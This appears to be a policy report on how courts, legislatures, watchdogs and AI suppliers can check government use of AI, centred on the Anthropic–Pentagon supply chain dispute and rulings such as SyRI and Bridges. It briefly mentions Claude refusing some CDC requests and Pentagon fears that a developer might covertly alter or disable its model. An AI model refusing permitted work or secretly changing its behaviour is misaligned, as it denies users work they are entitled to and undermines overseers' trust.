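The two companies do not seem to have published a comparable report on misuse by an American agency. This may partly reflect better behaviour, since American agencies answer to courts and Congress. They also work under different rules. According to The Vanguard USA's description of Anthropic's court petition, the Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government. American agencies may therefore be allowed to do things that would get a foreign spy banned. The developer also has no records to investigate when the model is used on a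 classified network.

Developers also have an incentive not to look for violations by American agencies. They could lose a contract by publishing a report on the Pentagon, even though officials in Washington welcome reports on Chinese hackers. The lack of published cases is therefore weak evidence that American agencies keep to the limits. Developers could state in each threat report how many government customers they can monitor and how many of those they investigated. Readers could then tell whether a developer had found no violations or had not looked for any.

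### Duties to report incidents

On 29 September 2026 Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would require large AI suppliers to report to the Pentagon. According to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026), it covers companies that have or seek Pentagon AI contracts worth at least $100 million in total, if they have spent $1 billion on AI research over three years or use a model from a company that has.

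A bipartisan Senate bill would give suppliers 72 hours to report a national security incident, such as the theft of a model's weights, and seven days to report a serious vulnerability or worrying behaviour by a model (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). Suppliers would have to certify at least every 90 days that their information was still accurate. The defence secretary would pass urgent notices to the armed services committees of Congress within seven days.

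The bill would help the Pentagon judge whether its suppliers are secure. It would do little to reveal misuse by the Pentagon, because suppliers would send their reports to the Pentagon. Its rules on insider threats could also discourage employees from reporting such misuse, unless the regulations distinguish lawful disclosure to Congress from theft.

A bill that Gillibrand introduced in June would do more about the Pentagon's own conduct. According to her office's summary, *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), the Pentagon would have to designate certain uses as "high-consequence", including lethal targeting and domestic surveillance. Each use would need realistic testing and written approval from either an under secretary of defense or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A written approval gives investigators a document to ask for and a person to question.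 But Emil Michael, who argued the Pentagon's case against Anthropic's limits, is an under secretary, so the approval could come from an official who wants rapid adoption. Responsible Statecraft's *Lawmakers pump brakes on military AI* reported that some arms control experts warned the bill's exceptions could weaken it or make it useless.

In May, a House subcommittee proposed a wider reporting programme, which the law firm Wiley describes in *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026). Incidents would include an AI system causing unintended harm or operating outside approved guardrails. This could cover a strike on the wrong building, but it might not cover a surveillance programme that worked as its managers intended, because the harm would be deliberate and the managers might have approved the guardrails.

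### Cleared staff and whistleblowers

Company employees with security clearances can see what their colleagues outside a classified network can't. OpenAI said it would involve such employees in its Pentagon work. They can spot a forbidden use and explain to officers what the model does badly, but secrecy law may stop them from telling their own managers what they saw.

Microsoft's experience in Israel suggests another risk, that staff who work closely with a military unit may come to see its needs as their own. The company says it is now reviewing how it handles security clearances in certain countries. A supplier's contract should specify which of its executives will hold clearances, and which inspector or congressional committee its staff may approach, so that staff who see the government exceed its limits have someone to tell.

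Insiders did more than either of Microsoft's reviews to expose Unit 8200's system. Microsoft has since let employees report concerns anonymously about how customers use its technology. That helps only if employees believe the company won't punish them. By September 2025, a dozen had lost their jobs or faced arrest after protests, according to The New Arab's *Microsoft cuts Israeli access*. Employees may fear punishment for a confidential report too, even though it is different from public protest.

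American law protects defence contractors' employees who report illegality or gross mismanagement to Congress or an inspector general, with separate rules for intelligence work. It may not protect those who report a use that breaks a supplier's limit but no law. The House proposal would create a protected channel for soldiers, civilian staff and contractors, including subcontractors at any level. But it would bar adverse contract action only when taken "on the basis of that report alone", so an agency could still take such action if it found a second reason.

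### A register whose entries can't be secret

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes a register of important decisions about frontier AI. An organisation would record each decision before acting on it. The entry would state who supplied the evidence, who objected and what they said, who decided, and whether anyone could still stop or reverse the decision. The outcome would be added later. An independent supervisor would read the whole entry, and the public would get a summary without the objectors' names.

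They also want armed forces to keep the register for every programme that uses frontier models. The government could classify an entry's contents but not its existence, and would have to say why it was withholding something and for how long. Legislatures could make this a condition of funding.

If the Pentagon office with location records for 500,000 people had to make such an entry, the public might see only the office, the date, the name of the responsible official, and a note that the official had gone ahead despite an objection. The method and the city would stay secret, but a senator would know about the decision and could ask for the full entry.

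Sometimes even the existence of an entry could warn an enemy, for example if a small unit that watches one country suddenly recorded ten decisions. In those cases, the government could instead publish a yearly total for a group of offices. Governments can publish totals even for secret work, as American intelligence agencies already do when they report how many foreigners they target each year under one of their largest surveillance programmes.

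The greater weakness is that an agency could leave decisions out of its register, as agencies can with public registers of algorithms. An inspector could look for gaps by comparing the entries with suppliers' bills. An office that pays for a million requests a month but records no decisions would need to explain the discrepancy. Rosenbacke and colleagues also concede that a record achieves little unless it can lead to a correction or a penalty. No military has tested the proposal, but a supplier could begin by asking for a contract clause that gives an inspector with security clearance access to both the agency's register and the supplier's usage totals.

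## Holding to the limits when a government retaliates

A contractual limit achieves little if the supplier drops it as soon as the customer threatens to retaliate. Anthropic kept its two limits, and the US government responded by ordering agencies to stop using its products and barring contractors from using them in Pentagon work. One federal court has since ruled against the government and another has ruled for it. The case was still open in late November 2026.

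### The contract and the ultimatum

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The fullest public record of the dispute is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). It states that American defence and intelligence agencies had been using Claude since 2024, and that the Pentagon had granted the company a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Anthropic's usage policy for military customers already prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

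That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on the Pentagon's AI portal, GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. From December to early March, Amodei and Emil Michael exchanged polite emails and draft wording. Amodei made the arguments he later repeated in public, and also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

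Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply goods and services needed for national defence. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the designation would imply that Claude was too risky for the Pentagon to use, while invoking the Act would imply that the Pentagon needed it. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

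### The orders and the designations

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order telling every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. The order gave the Pentagon and similar users six months to phase it out. Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition.

A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, that would have stopped cloud companies that served the Pentagon from renting computers to Anthropic.

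Agencies began to comply the same day. The government's personnel office blocked access to Claude, and the agency that looks after American nuclear weapons issued stop-work orders. On 3 March Hegseth signed formal designations under two statutes. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all Pentagon systems within 180 days (by 1 September), and extended the ban to contractors' work for the department.

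The negotiations had not quite ended. On the morning of 4 March, a day after the designations, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here".

### Why the case went to two courts

The two statutes give the Pentagon similar powers but define the danger differently.

| | Section 3252 (first passed in 2010) | Section 4713 (passed in 2018) |
|---|---|---|
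| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" |
| What it protects | National security systems | Certain information technology products |
| Notice before the decision | To committees of Congress | To the supplier, unless the matter is urgent |
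| Where the supplier can sue | A federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington |

Under both laws, the secretary must also find that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available.

Congress requires challenges to Section 4713 decisions to go directly to the D.C. Circuit. But Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) explains that an appeals court generally can't be the first to hear other federal claims, such as those about the president's order. Anthropic therefore filed two cases on 9 March, one in Washington and one in San Francisco.

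The early rulings differed. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended the president's order, Hegseth's announcement and the Section 3252 designation. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the Section 4713 designation. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The Pentagon could therefore keep removing Claude despite the California ruling.

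### The Pentagon's reasons

An army that builds a model into its planning has to know that the model will do what officers ask. Anthropic trains each new version of Claude and so influences what it will refuse to do. The Pentagon could keep an old version whose behaviour it knew, but that version would soon be out of date. Testing helps, but nobody can fully inspect how a large model reaches its answers. Government lawyers told Lin they feared that Anthropic might secretly change a future version to reflect the company's moral judgements.

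Michael also had particular incidents in mind. He said that in a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the two limits. Then an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad, apparently the Caracas raid. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes Michael as writing that this raised doubts about whether the company would disable its software. Claude had also refused some requests from the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025.

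Anthropic had answers to the last two incidents. The health agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. Before the designations, Amodei had confirmed that he did not object to the operation. But the Pentagon could reasonably reply that it did not want to depend on the company's reassurance each time.

The government's best argument for going beyond an ordinary cancellation is that ending only the Pentagon's own contract would have left Claude inside products that subcontractors supplied. AFPI, a think tank aligned with Trump, argues that a company can't expect the benefits of being embedded in military systems and also keep "a private veto over lawful operations".

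Michael put the point about suppliers more strongly in a CNBC interview on 20 November, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He said that Anthropic's terms forbade weapons development, although much of the Pentagon's supply chain develops weapons. But RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic had allowed the military to use Claude for weapons development. Michael may have been describing the stricter commercial policy, which could apply to contractors that bought Claude for themselves. If so, the two sides could have solved much of the problem by extending the military policy to those contractors.

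### Judge Lin's ruling

On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. To prove retaliation, the company had to show that the Constitution protected its speech, that the government's measures would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for those measures. The government did not dispute the deterrent effect. It argued that statements about a contract negotiation weren't protected speech, but Lin rejected that argument because the subject was of great public importance.

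She judged motive largely from the officials' own words. In his announcement, Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". Michael had written in a memo that the risk grew as the company behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The two limits had been in place for two years, yet nobody in the government had recorded a supply chain concern until the dispute became public.

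The government then had to prove that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused in private. Lin found that it had not proved this. Its lawyers had said they would fear hidden changes to the model whatever the contract allowed, so by their own account, signing would not have removed the risk.

She also ruled that Anthropic did not meet Section 3252's definition, because she read the statute as aimed at covert acts by an adversary and Anthropic had stated its terms openly. Asking questions or insisting on a contract term does not make a supplier a potential enemy of the United States.

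The designation rested on thin evidence, a four-page memo that Michael wrote one business day after Hegseth announced the decision. Michael told the court that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation, then dropped the claim a week later. The Pentagon's own rules required the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but Michael did so while he was negotiating the contract. The official trying to get better terms from Anthropic was therefore also judging whether the company was dangerous. Lin found no sign that anyone had seriously considered less intrusive measures, such as ending the contract.

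The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to forbid contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. Anthropic lost one of its broader claims, that the president's order exceeded his constitutional powers.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling and the dissent

Four weeks later, on 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it.

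Section 4713's definition requires that somebody manipulate a product's design or operation, and that the effect be to deny, disrupt or otherwise manipulate what the product does. Katsas reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude's design when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks, and that a refusal denies the user a function. He required no bad motive, because the statute covers "any person" and does not mention an adversary. He accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions", but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

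This also answered Anthropic's argument that it could not access a model already running on military systems. The company would still shape the next version, and Katsas wrote that the Pentagon could not use AI systems "trapped in amber". He allowed Hegseth to make a "clean break" rather than examine every contractor's use of Claude. He also held that any error in failing to give advance notice was harmless, because Anthropic had later received the Pentagon's evidence and responded to it without changing Hegseth's mind.

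Katsas found no retaliation either. The Pentagon had tolerated Anthropic's safety advocacy for years and acted only when the company refused an essential contract term.

He said he had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of Section 3252, and the two interpretations of the statutes are compatible. The findings about motive are harder to reconcile, since Hegseth signed both designations on the same day. The refused contract term explains why the Pentagon wanted Claude out of its systems, but not why Hegseth tried to ban all commercial dealings with the company or why officials wrote so much about its attitude. Lin's account fits those facts better.

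Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and so covers only subversive or deceptive acts. In her view, Congress had not meant to punish "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions the government disliked. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

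The majority has a fair textual argument, because Congress wrote "adversary" in the earlier law and "any person" in the later one. But its reading makes "sabotage" almost redundant, since anyone who sabotages a product also manipulates it. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) also looks beyond the dictionary that the majority used, arguing that Congress's own statements about the law point to different threats from the one the court described.

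The majority's reading also covers many suppliers. A law firm's analysis in the National Law Review gives the example of a software company that can cut off a customer for not paying, and so could "deny" the government access. A company that sends software updates could likewise "manipulate" its product. Every leading AI developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so under this reading the secretary could probably designate any of them.

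The ruling leaves suppliers that want technical limits with an awkward choice, because a limit built into a model is harder for a customer to ignore than one in a contract but easier to describe as manipulation. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic's two disputed limits were purely contractual in the military version of Claude, and the company could not enforce them technically. Anthropic still lost, because Katsas relied on the company's training of the model more generally.

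### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. It also objected that Hegseth had skipped the notice Congress required.

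Leon Panetta, a former defence secretary and CIA director, supported the request, as did other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians (Law360, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). AFPI opposed it in a brief that cited Anthropic's own warnings about the dangers of frontier models (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). On 18 November the government told the court that the case raised no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026). That is hard to accept, because the majority's definition could cover many suppliers.

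The request for the full court to take the case was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed panels that sided with the executive. Those cases show that the court is willing to reverse such panels, but they don't show how often it denies similar requests, and appeals courts grant very few of them.

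A rehearing would not by itself lift the designation, and contractors can't use Anthropic's products in Pentagon work until a court suspends or overturns it. Lin's ruling may also face further appeals. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that the government "only had to win once" to put companies that rely on Claude at risk.

### What refusal cost

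The contract itself was small for Anthropic. In February 2026 the company's annual run rate, its current revenue scaled up to a full year, was $14 billion. The contract's $200 million ceiling was about 1.4% of that, or 0.7% a year over the agreement's two years.

The bar on contractors threatened much more. Anthropic told Lin that if all the government's measures took effect, it would lose 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and similar customers, and "multiple billions of dollars" of its 2026 revenue. More than 100 business customers had contacted the company, worried about being associated with it. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract stopped using Claude for a Food and Drug Administration project unrelated to defence.

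| Possible loss | Amount | Share of $14 billion run rate |
|---|---|---|
| One year of the contract, at its ceiling | $100 million | 0.7% |
| The whole contract, at its ceiling | $200 million | 1.4% |
| "Multiple billions", if that means $2 billion | $2 billion | 14% |
| "Multiple billions", if that means $5 billion | $5 billion | 36% |

A supplier deciding whether to refuse has to add the risk of retaliation to the value of the contract:

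expected cost = value of the contract + chance of a wider bar × loss from that bar

Losing the contract would cost Anthropic $200 million, and a wider bar could cost it another $2 billion. Even a 10% chance of the wider bar doubles the expected cost of refusing, from $200 million to $400 million. Hegseth had spelled out the threat two days before Amodei publicly refused, so Anthropic must have thought the chance was much higher than 10%.

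Anthropic's actual loss is unknown but probably smaller than it feared. Its estimate assumed that Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings would stay in force, but Lin stopped it within a month. *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, an Associated Press story carried by myMotherLode, reports that the D.C. Circuit's ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government. It is also unclear whether the Pentagon has ended the original contract. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse says that the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with the company, but the government argued before Lin that it had not yet terminated them.

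Some contractors may still drop Claude altogether. The ban covers its use "as part of the performance of" a federal contract, and the National Law Review's analysis asks whether that includes an accounting tool that runs on Claude and indirectly supports the work. A contractor that isn't sure may find it easier to stop using Claude across the whole company.

Investors do not seem to have been deterred. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November, a record for a share offering, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. The next morning, Michael said on CNBC that the company was "definitely" a supply chain risk. Its shares were trading about 10% below their first closing price that morning, but they were already falling, so the interview may not have been the cause. Still, the episode shows that a designation lets officials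 keep damaging a company's reputation long after the contract has ended.

### What a smaller firm could have done

A firm with less money might not have survived long enough to win. Suppose a company earns $40 million a year, including $24 million from the Pentagon and its contractors. Anthropic predicted that it would lose 50% to 100% of its own income from those sources. At that rate, the smaller company's total revenue would fall by 30% to 60%. The D.C. Circuit ruled 206 days after the designation, by which time the company would have lost about $7 million to $14 million, not counting the cost of two lawsuits.

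A company's best protection would be to settle whether the Pentagon accepts its limits before the Pentagon depends on its product. It could put the limits in its bid and withdraw if the Pentagon rejected them. Katsas's reasoning concerned the risk of keeping Claude in military systems, so a company whose product was never installed there would be a less obvious target, though not completely safe. A contract for a narrow task, such as translating repair manuals, would also exclude surveillance and targeting.

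If it did sell more widely, it could ask the Pentagon to acknowledge each restriction in writing as an agreed feature of the product. A later secretary could still invoke Section 4713, but a claim of hidden manipulation would be less believable. It could also limit military work to a share of revenue that it could afford to lose.

A firm that received a designation would have 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit, and might need a separate case in a district court. It would want allies quickly. Trade associations supported Anthropic, and TechNet's *Trade Associations Amicus Brief* (2026) argued that Anthropic's designation threatened other technology companies' ability to supply the government. Such briefs help with the legal argument, but a small firm would still need money to pay its staff while it waits.

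A firm that refuses a government's term faces a difficult choice about whether to speak publicly. If Lin is right about the motive, a firm that refuses quietly may escape retaliation, but if retaliation came anyway, its free-speech claim would be weaker because it would have said little for the government to punish. If the D.C. Circuit is right, refusing the term was enough to bring on the designation, so silence would not have prevented it.

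It would be reasonable for some small firms to accept the any-lawful-use term, especially for a product that several competitors also sell. Refusing would do little for the people at risk and might put the firm out of business. This argument is weaker for a firm whose product is unusually good at tracking people, because the agency could not easily replace it.

### Did the limits hold?

Anthropic never agreed to drop its limits, and no public evidence shows that the Pentagon broke them. But the armed forces kept using Claude in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, on networks that Anthropic could not see, so the company can't be sure that its limits were respected. By November, Michael said that the Pentagon no longer used Claude for "war activities" or for anything else that Anthropic refused to allow, but he did not say what it still used Claude for.

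Anthropic's limits covered only its own model and did not stop the Pentagon from doing the same things with another company's. Rivals soon signed, some on weaker terms, so the military kept its access to frontier models, although it had to replace Claude in systems built around it. By refusing, Anthropic kept its model out of uses it thought wrong, drew public attention to those uses and may have helped OpenAI get better wording.

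The government was much less willing to do without Anthropic when the company had something that others lacked. In April, soon after the designations, Anthropic briefed officials on its Mythos model, and senior White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together. News outlets reported that NASA and the NSA had begun using the model. Michael told CNBC in May that Mythos was "a separate national security moment". But a lead over competitors, and the bargaining power it brings, may last only a few months.

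Later suppliers have reason to be cautious about refusing. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies told Lin that the government's measures would discourage open debate about the technology's risks, and contractors' associations said their members feared similar treatment. These statements came from people who wanted Anthropic to win. Most Pentagon contracts are secret, so outsiders can't count the companies that have given up a limit because of the case. OpenAI obtained a restriction on the use of purchased data in March, but that was before the D.C. Circuit ruled that a supplier's own restrictions could justify a designation. A company that asks for the same restriction now will be negotiating with a customer that has already designated a supplier and won in court.

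## Using courts, legislatures and international bodies as checks

A supplier's limit covers only its own model, but a court order or a statute can restrain an agency whichever company it buys from. In judging whether a public body can act as a check, it helps to ask whether it can learn that the government is using AI, evaluate the use and stop it, and whether it depends on the executive it is meant to check. Failing just one of these tests can make the check useless. A court with the power to ban a system can't act if the people affected never find out about it, and a watchdog with access to secret files may have its members removed when it objects.

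### Three rulings on state AI

The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to look for welfare and tax fraud. The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) describes how it worked. Municipalities, benefit agencies, the tax authority and other bodies pooled their records on people's work, homes, property and taxes. Software compared the records with a list of warning signs, such as a bank balance that grew very quickly, or two benefit claimants who registered different addresses but lived together. Each sign added points, with more for rarer signs, and a total above a threshold could lead to an investigation.

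The government kept the scoring secret. It did not have to tell people that it had analysed their data or flagged them, though a flag could stay on file for two years. Of the 21 completed projects that had used SyRI or its forerunners by 2014, 19 focused on particular neighbourhoods. Philip Alston, then the UN's special rapporteur on extreme poverty, warned the judges of the threat to the poorest people, according to the American Society of International Law.

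Rights groups, a trade union federation and two authors challenged the SyRI legislation as a whole, so they did not have to prove that the system had wrongly flagged anyone. In February 2020 The Hague District Court declared that the legislation had no binding effect. The judges accepted that fraud was costly enough to justify linking records and did not require proof in advance that SyRI worked. The legislation failed because nobody outside the government, including the judges, could verify how the system picked people. Other agencies that keep their models secret may therefore have trouble defending them in court.

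The government did not appeal, and it stopped using SyRI. But the case did not settle how far the state may go in profiling its residents, and in 2024 the Dutch parliament passed a wider law on data sharing between public bodies, which critics nicknamed "Super SyRI".

British judges were more lenient towards police facial recognition. South Wales Police used live cameras at public events about 50 times between 2017 and 2019, with watchlists of 400 to 800 people. The cameras may have scanned 500,000 faces, nearly all belonging to people the police were not looking for. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner who had twice been near the cameras, lost in the High Court but won on three of his five grounds in the Court of Appeal (*R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police*, 2020).

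The judges held that officers had too much freedom to choose where to put the cameras and whom to put on a watchlist. They also found that the force's assessment of the data protection risks was deficient and that it had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. Bridges lost on proportionality because the court weighed the system's possible benefits against its effect on him alone, which it considered minor. That approach makes it hard to successfully challenge a system that intrudes slightly on each of half a million people.

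Tomlinson (2020) called *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* the first successful legal challenge to facial recognition technology. The data protection regulator, the ICO (2020), said that the public would trust police use of the technology only if there was a clear legal framework. Police forces tightened their policies and kept using it, and by 2026 the High Court was satisfied with the Metropolitan Police's policy. The Bridges case led to better rules, which have since made it easier for police to defend using more cameras.

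Nikolay Glukhin, a protester in Russia, eventually won his case but could not change what the police did. In August 2019 he travelled on the Moscow underground with a life-size cardboard figure of an arrested activist. Police found pictures of him on the messaging app Telegram, identified him within two days and arrested him at an underground station a week after his protest. A court fined him about €283 for failing to give notice of a demonstration.

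Glukhin could not prove that the police had used facial recognition, because Russian law did not require them to record it. In *Case of Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights inferred its use from the speed of the identification, the lack of any other explanation and the government's references to rules on cameras. The court found that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and free expression. American judges have been less willing to help claimants who lack such proof. In 2013 the US Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a law on foreign surveillance, by five votes to four, because the lawyers, journalists and rights groups who brought it could not show that interception of their own communications was "certainly impending".

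Russia had left the European human rights system by the time Glukhin won, but it remained answerable for acts up to 16 September 2022, as Biometric Update's *ECJ hits Russia with human rights violations due to facial recognition use* explains. The European Court of Human Rights (2026) still delivers judgments against Russia, but Russia no longer carries them out. Of the 156 judgments in 2025, 153 found at least one violation. A rights group said in October 2025 that Moscow police were using facial recognition to detain men who had gone to court to contest their conscription, according to The Moscow Times' *Moscow Using Facial Recognition to Detain Men Challenging Military Conscription* (2025). Police stopped one of them, a 19-year-old, in the metro and took him to a conscription centre, where they were reportedly holding about 20 others.

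None of the three judgments banned the technology. Cocito (2024) reads the Strasbourg ruling in *Glukhin v. Russia* as requiring detailed rules and safeguards, and the Dutch and British judges also objected mainly to missing safeguards. A government that loses such a case can often write better rules and continue using the technology. For a developer judging a country's courts, the most useful evidence is what the government did after the last case it lost.

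### A duty that nobody can invoke

People can hardly challenge AI's part in a decision if they don't know it had one. Under North Carolina's policy, state agencies "shall provide notice" to people whom their AI may affect, but the policy, by its own terms, creates no enforceable right. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) uses this as its main example of a duty that binds an agency but gives the affected person nothing to invoke. An official who forgets the notice may have to answer to a superior, but a benefits claimant who should have received it has no way under the policy to insist on it.

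The researchers interviewed nine members of North Carolina's AI council and read 49 documents, 31 of them about the state. State agencies must keep inventories of their AI systems, and a roadmap published in July 2026 gives each of its 25 recommendations an owner and a date. People refused public assistance can appeal to a county hearing, a state hearing and then the courts. But the researchers found nothing in force that gave people a specific right to learn that the state had used AI, challenge its role or have its errors corrected.

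Notifying people that software was involved in a decision can greatly increase the number of errors corrected. Suppose, using invented rates, that a system wrongly flags 1,000 people. If 10% learn that software was involved, a fifth of those challenge the decision and half of the challenges succeed, 10 people get a correction. If all 1,000 were notified and the other rates stayed the same, 100 people would get one. A single ruling, such as the one on SyRI, can help everyone affected at once, but someone still has to know enough to bring the case.

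Gaikwad and colleagues explain the gap mostly by who has the authority to do what. A governor can order agencies to list their systems, but a right to sue needs the legislature, and a complaints office needs staff. As one council member told them, "The strategic roadmap has recommendations, the budget has mandates". Similarly, a 2024 federal memorandum required agencies to give people notice and a chance to opt out, but its April 2025 replacement dropped both requirements and kept the inventories.

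The researchers also warn of "legitimacy before protection", in which legislators see inventories and a published plan and conclude that they have dealt with AI, before anyone can use a binding complaints procedure. They have not shown that this is happening. Their evidence is also much more limited outside North Carolina, because they read only one report from each of the 18 other states. Still, a developer can use the distinction to test an agency's promises by asking who could enforce them if the agency broke them.

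### Watchdogs inside the executive

American inspectors general can often see what courts can't. Each one audits a department from within, has a legal right to its records, and reports to Congress as well as to the head of the department. In 2023 the inspector general for the Department of Homeland Security reported that three of its agencies had bought phone location data without completing the required privacy assessments. One of them, Immigration and Customs Enforcement, rejected a recommendation to stop using the data until it had completed the assessments, and the inspector general had no power to make it stop.

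The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a five-member federal body, reviews counterterrorism programmes, including secret ones. In 2014 it concluded that the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records lacked a sound legal basis and had not made a concrete difference to any investigation of a threat to the United States. Congress ended the programme the next year. The board could only give advice, which led to change because legislators were ready to act on it.

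President Trump tested the independence of inspectors general and the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board in January 2025. He dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Pentagon's, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice and detailed reasons that the law requires. A judge ruled in September that the dismissals were unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors, reasoning that the president could give notice and dismiss them again. Trump also removed three members of the privacy board, leaving it with one member when it needs three to act. A judge ruled for two of them in May 2025, but an appeals court suspended that ruling during the appeal.

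The president's defenders argue that voters hold him responsible for the executive, so he must be able to choose who works in it, and that a watchdog nobody can remove is unaccountable. This is a serious argument about democracy, similar to Emil Michael's against letting companies set limits. But if it is right, these watchdogs can check careless agencies but not the president. An inspector general may still expose a badly tested welfare system, but would take a personal risk by exposing surveillance that the president wanted.

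Some countries require current or former judges to approve certain intelligence activities. In Britain, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner and his colleagues, who are current or former senior judges, must approve the most intrusive surveillance warrants after a minister has signed them. Canada's Intelligence Commissioner, a retired judge, must approve certain authorisations before they take effect.

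| Watchdog | Can it learn of a secret use? | Can it stop the use? | Who can remove its members? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US inspectors general | Yes, though the defence secretary can block an inquiry on security grounds | No | The president, after giving Congress notice |
| US privacy board | Yes, in counterterrorism | No | The president, subject to the court dispute |
| UK Investigatory Powers Commissioner | Yes, by inspection and from agencies' own reports | Yes, by refusing a warrant | Normally only both houses of Parliament |
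| Canada's Intelligence Commissioner | Mainly from the authorisations it receives | Yes, by refusing an authorisation | The cabinet, but only for good cause |

The British and Canadian commissioners are a more credible check, but they still rely on agencies to be honest. MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence service, mishandled intercepted data for years and did not tell the commissioner until 2019. The commissioners' approvals also focus more on how agencies collect and hold data than on how they analyse it, so a commissioner may approve a database without examining the model that will search it.

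### What Congress can do

A legislature has the strongest powers of any domestic check, because it can demand evidence, change the law and withhold money. After the attacks of September 2001, the Pentagon's research agency began Total Information Awareness, a forerunner of today's surveillance tools that aimed to find terrorists by searching records of purchases, travel and communications. Congress cut off the programme's funding in 2003 but allowed some of the tools to continue for foreign intelligence under a classified part of the budget. The National Journal reported in 2006 that parts of the programme had moved to the NSA.

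The military AI bills before Congress mostly set out who must approve a use of AI and who must be told about failures. Senator Gillibrand's bill would require written approval from senior officials to use AI for lethal targeting or domestic surveillance. The Senate incident-reporting bill would mainly give the Pentagon information about its suppliers. A Senate committee has also proposed a legal requirement for human judgement over the use of force, which would bind the Pentagon more firmly.

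These proposals do little about purchased data. The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would have stopped police and intelligence agencies from buying records they would otherwise need a court order to obtain. Under it, an intelligence office could not have bought the location histories of half a million people and used a model to analyse them. The House passed the bill 219 to 199 in April 2024, but the Senate never voted on it, so it lapsed. The Biden administration opposed it, which suggests that executives of both parties want to keep this power.

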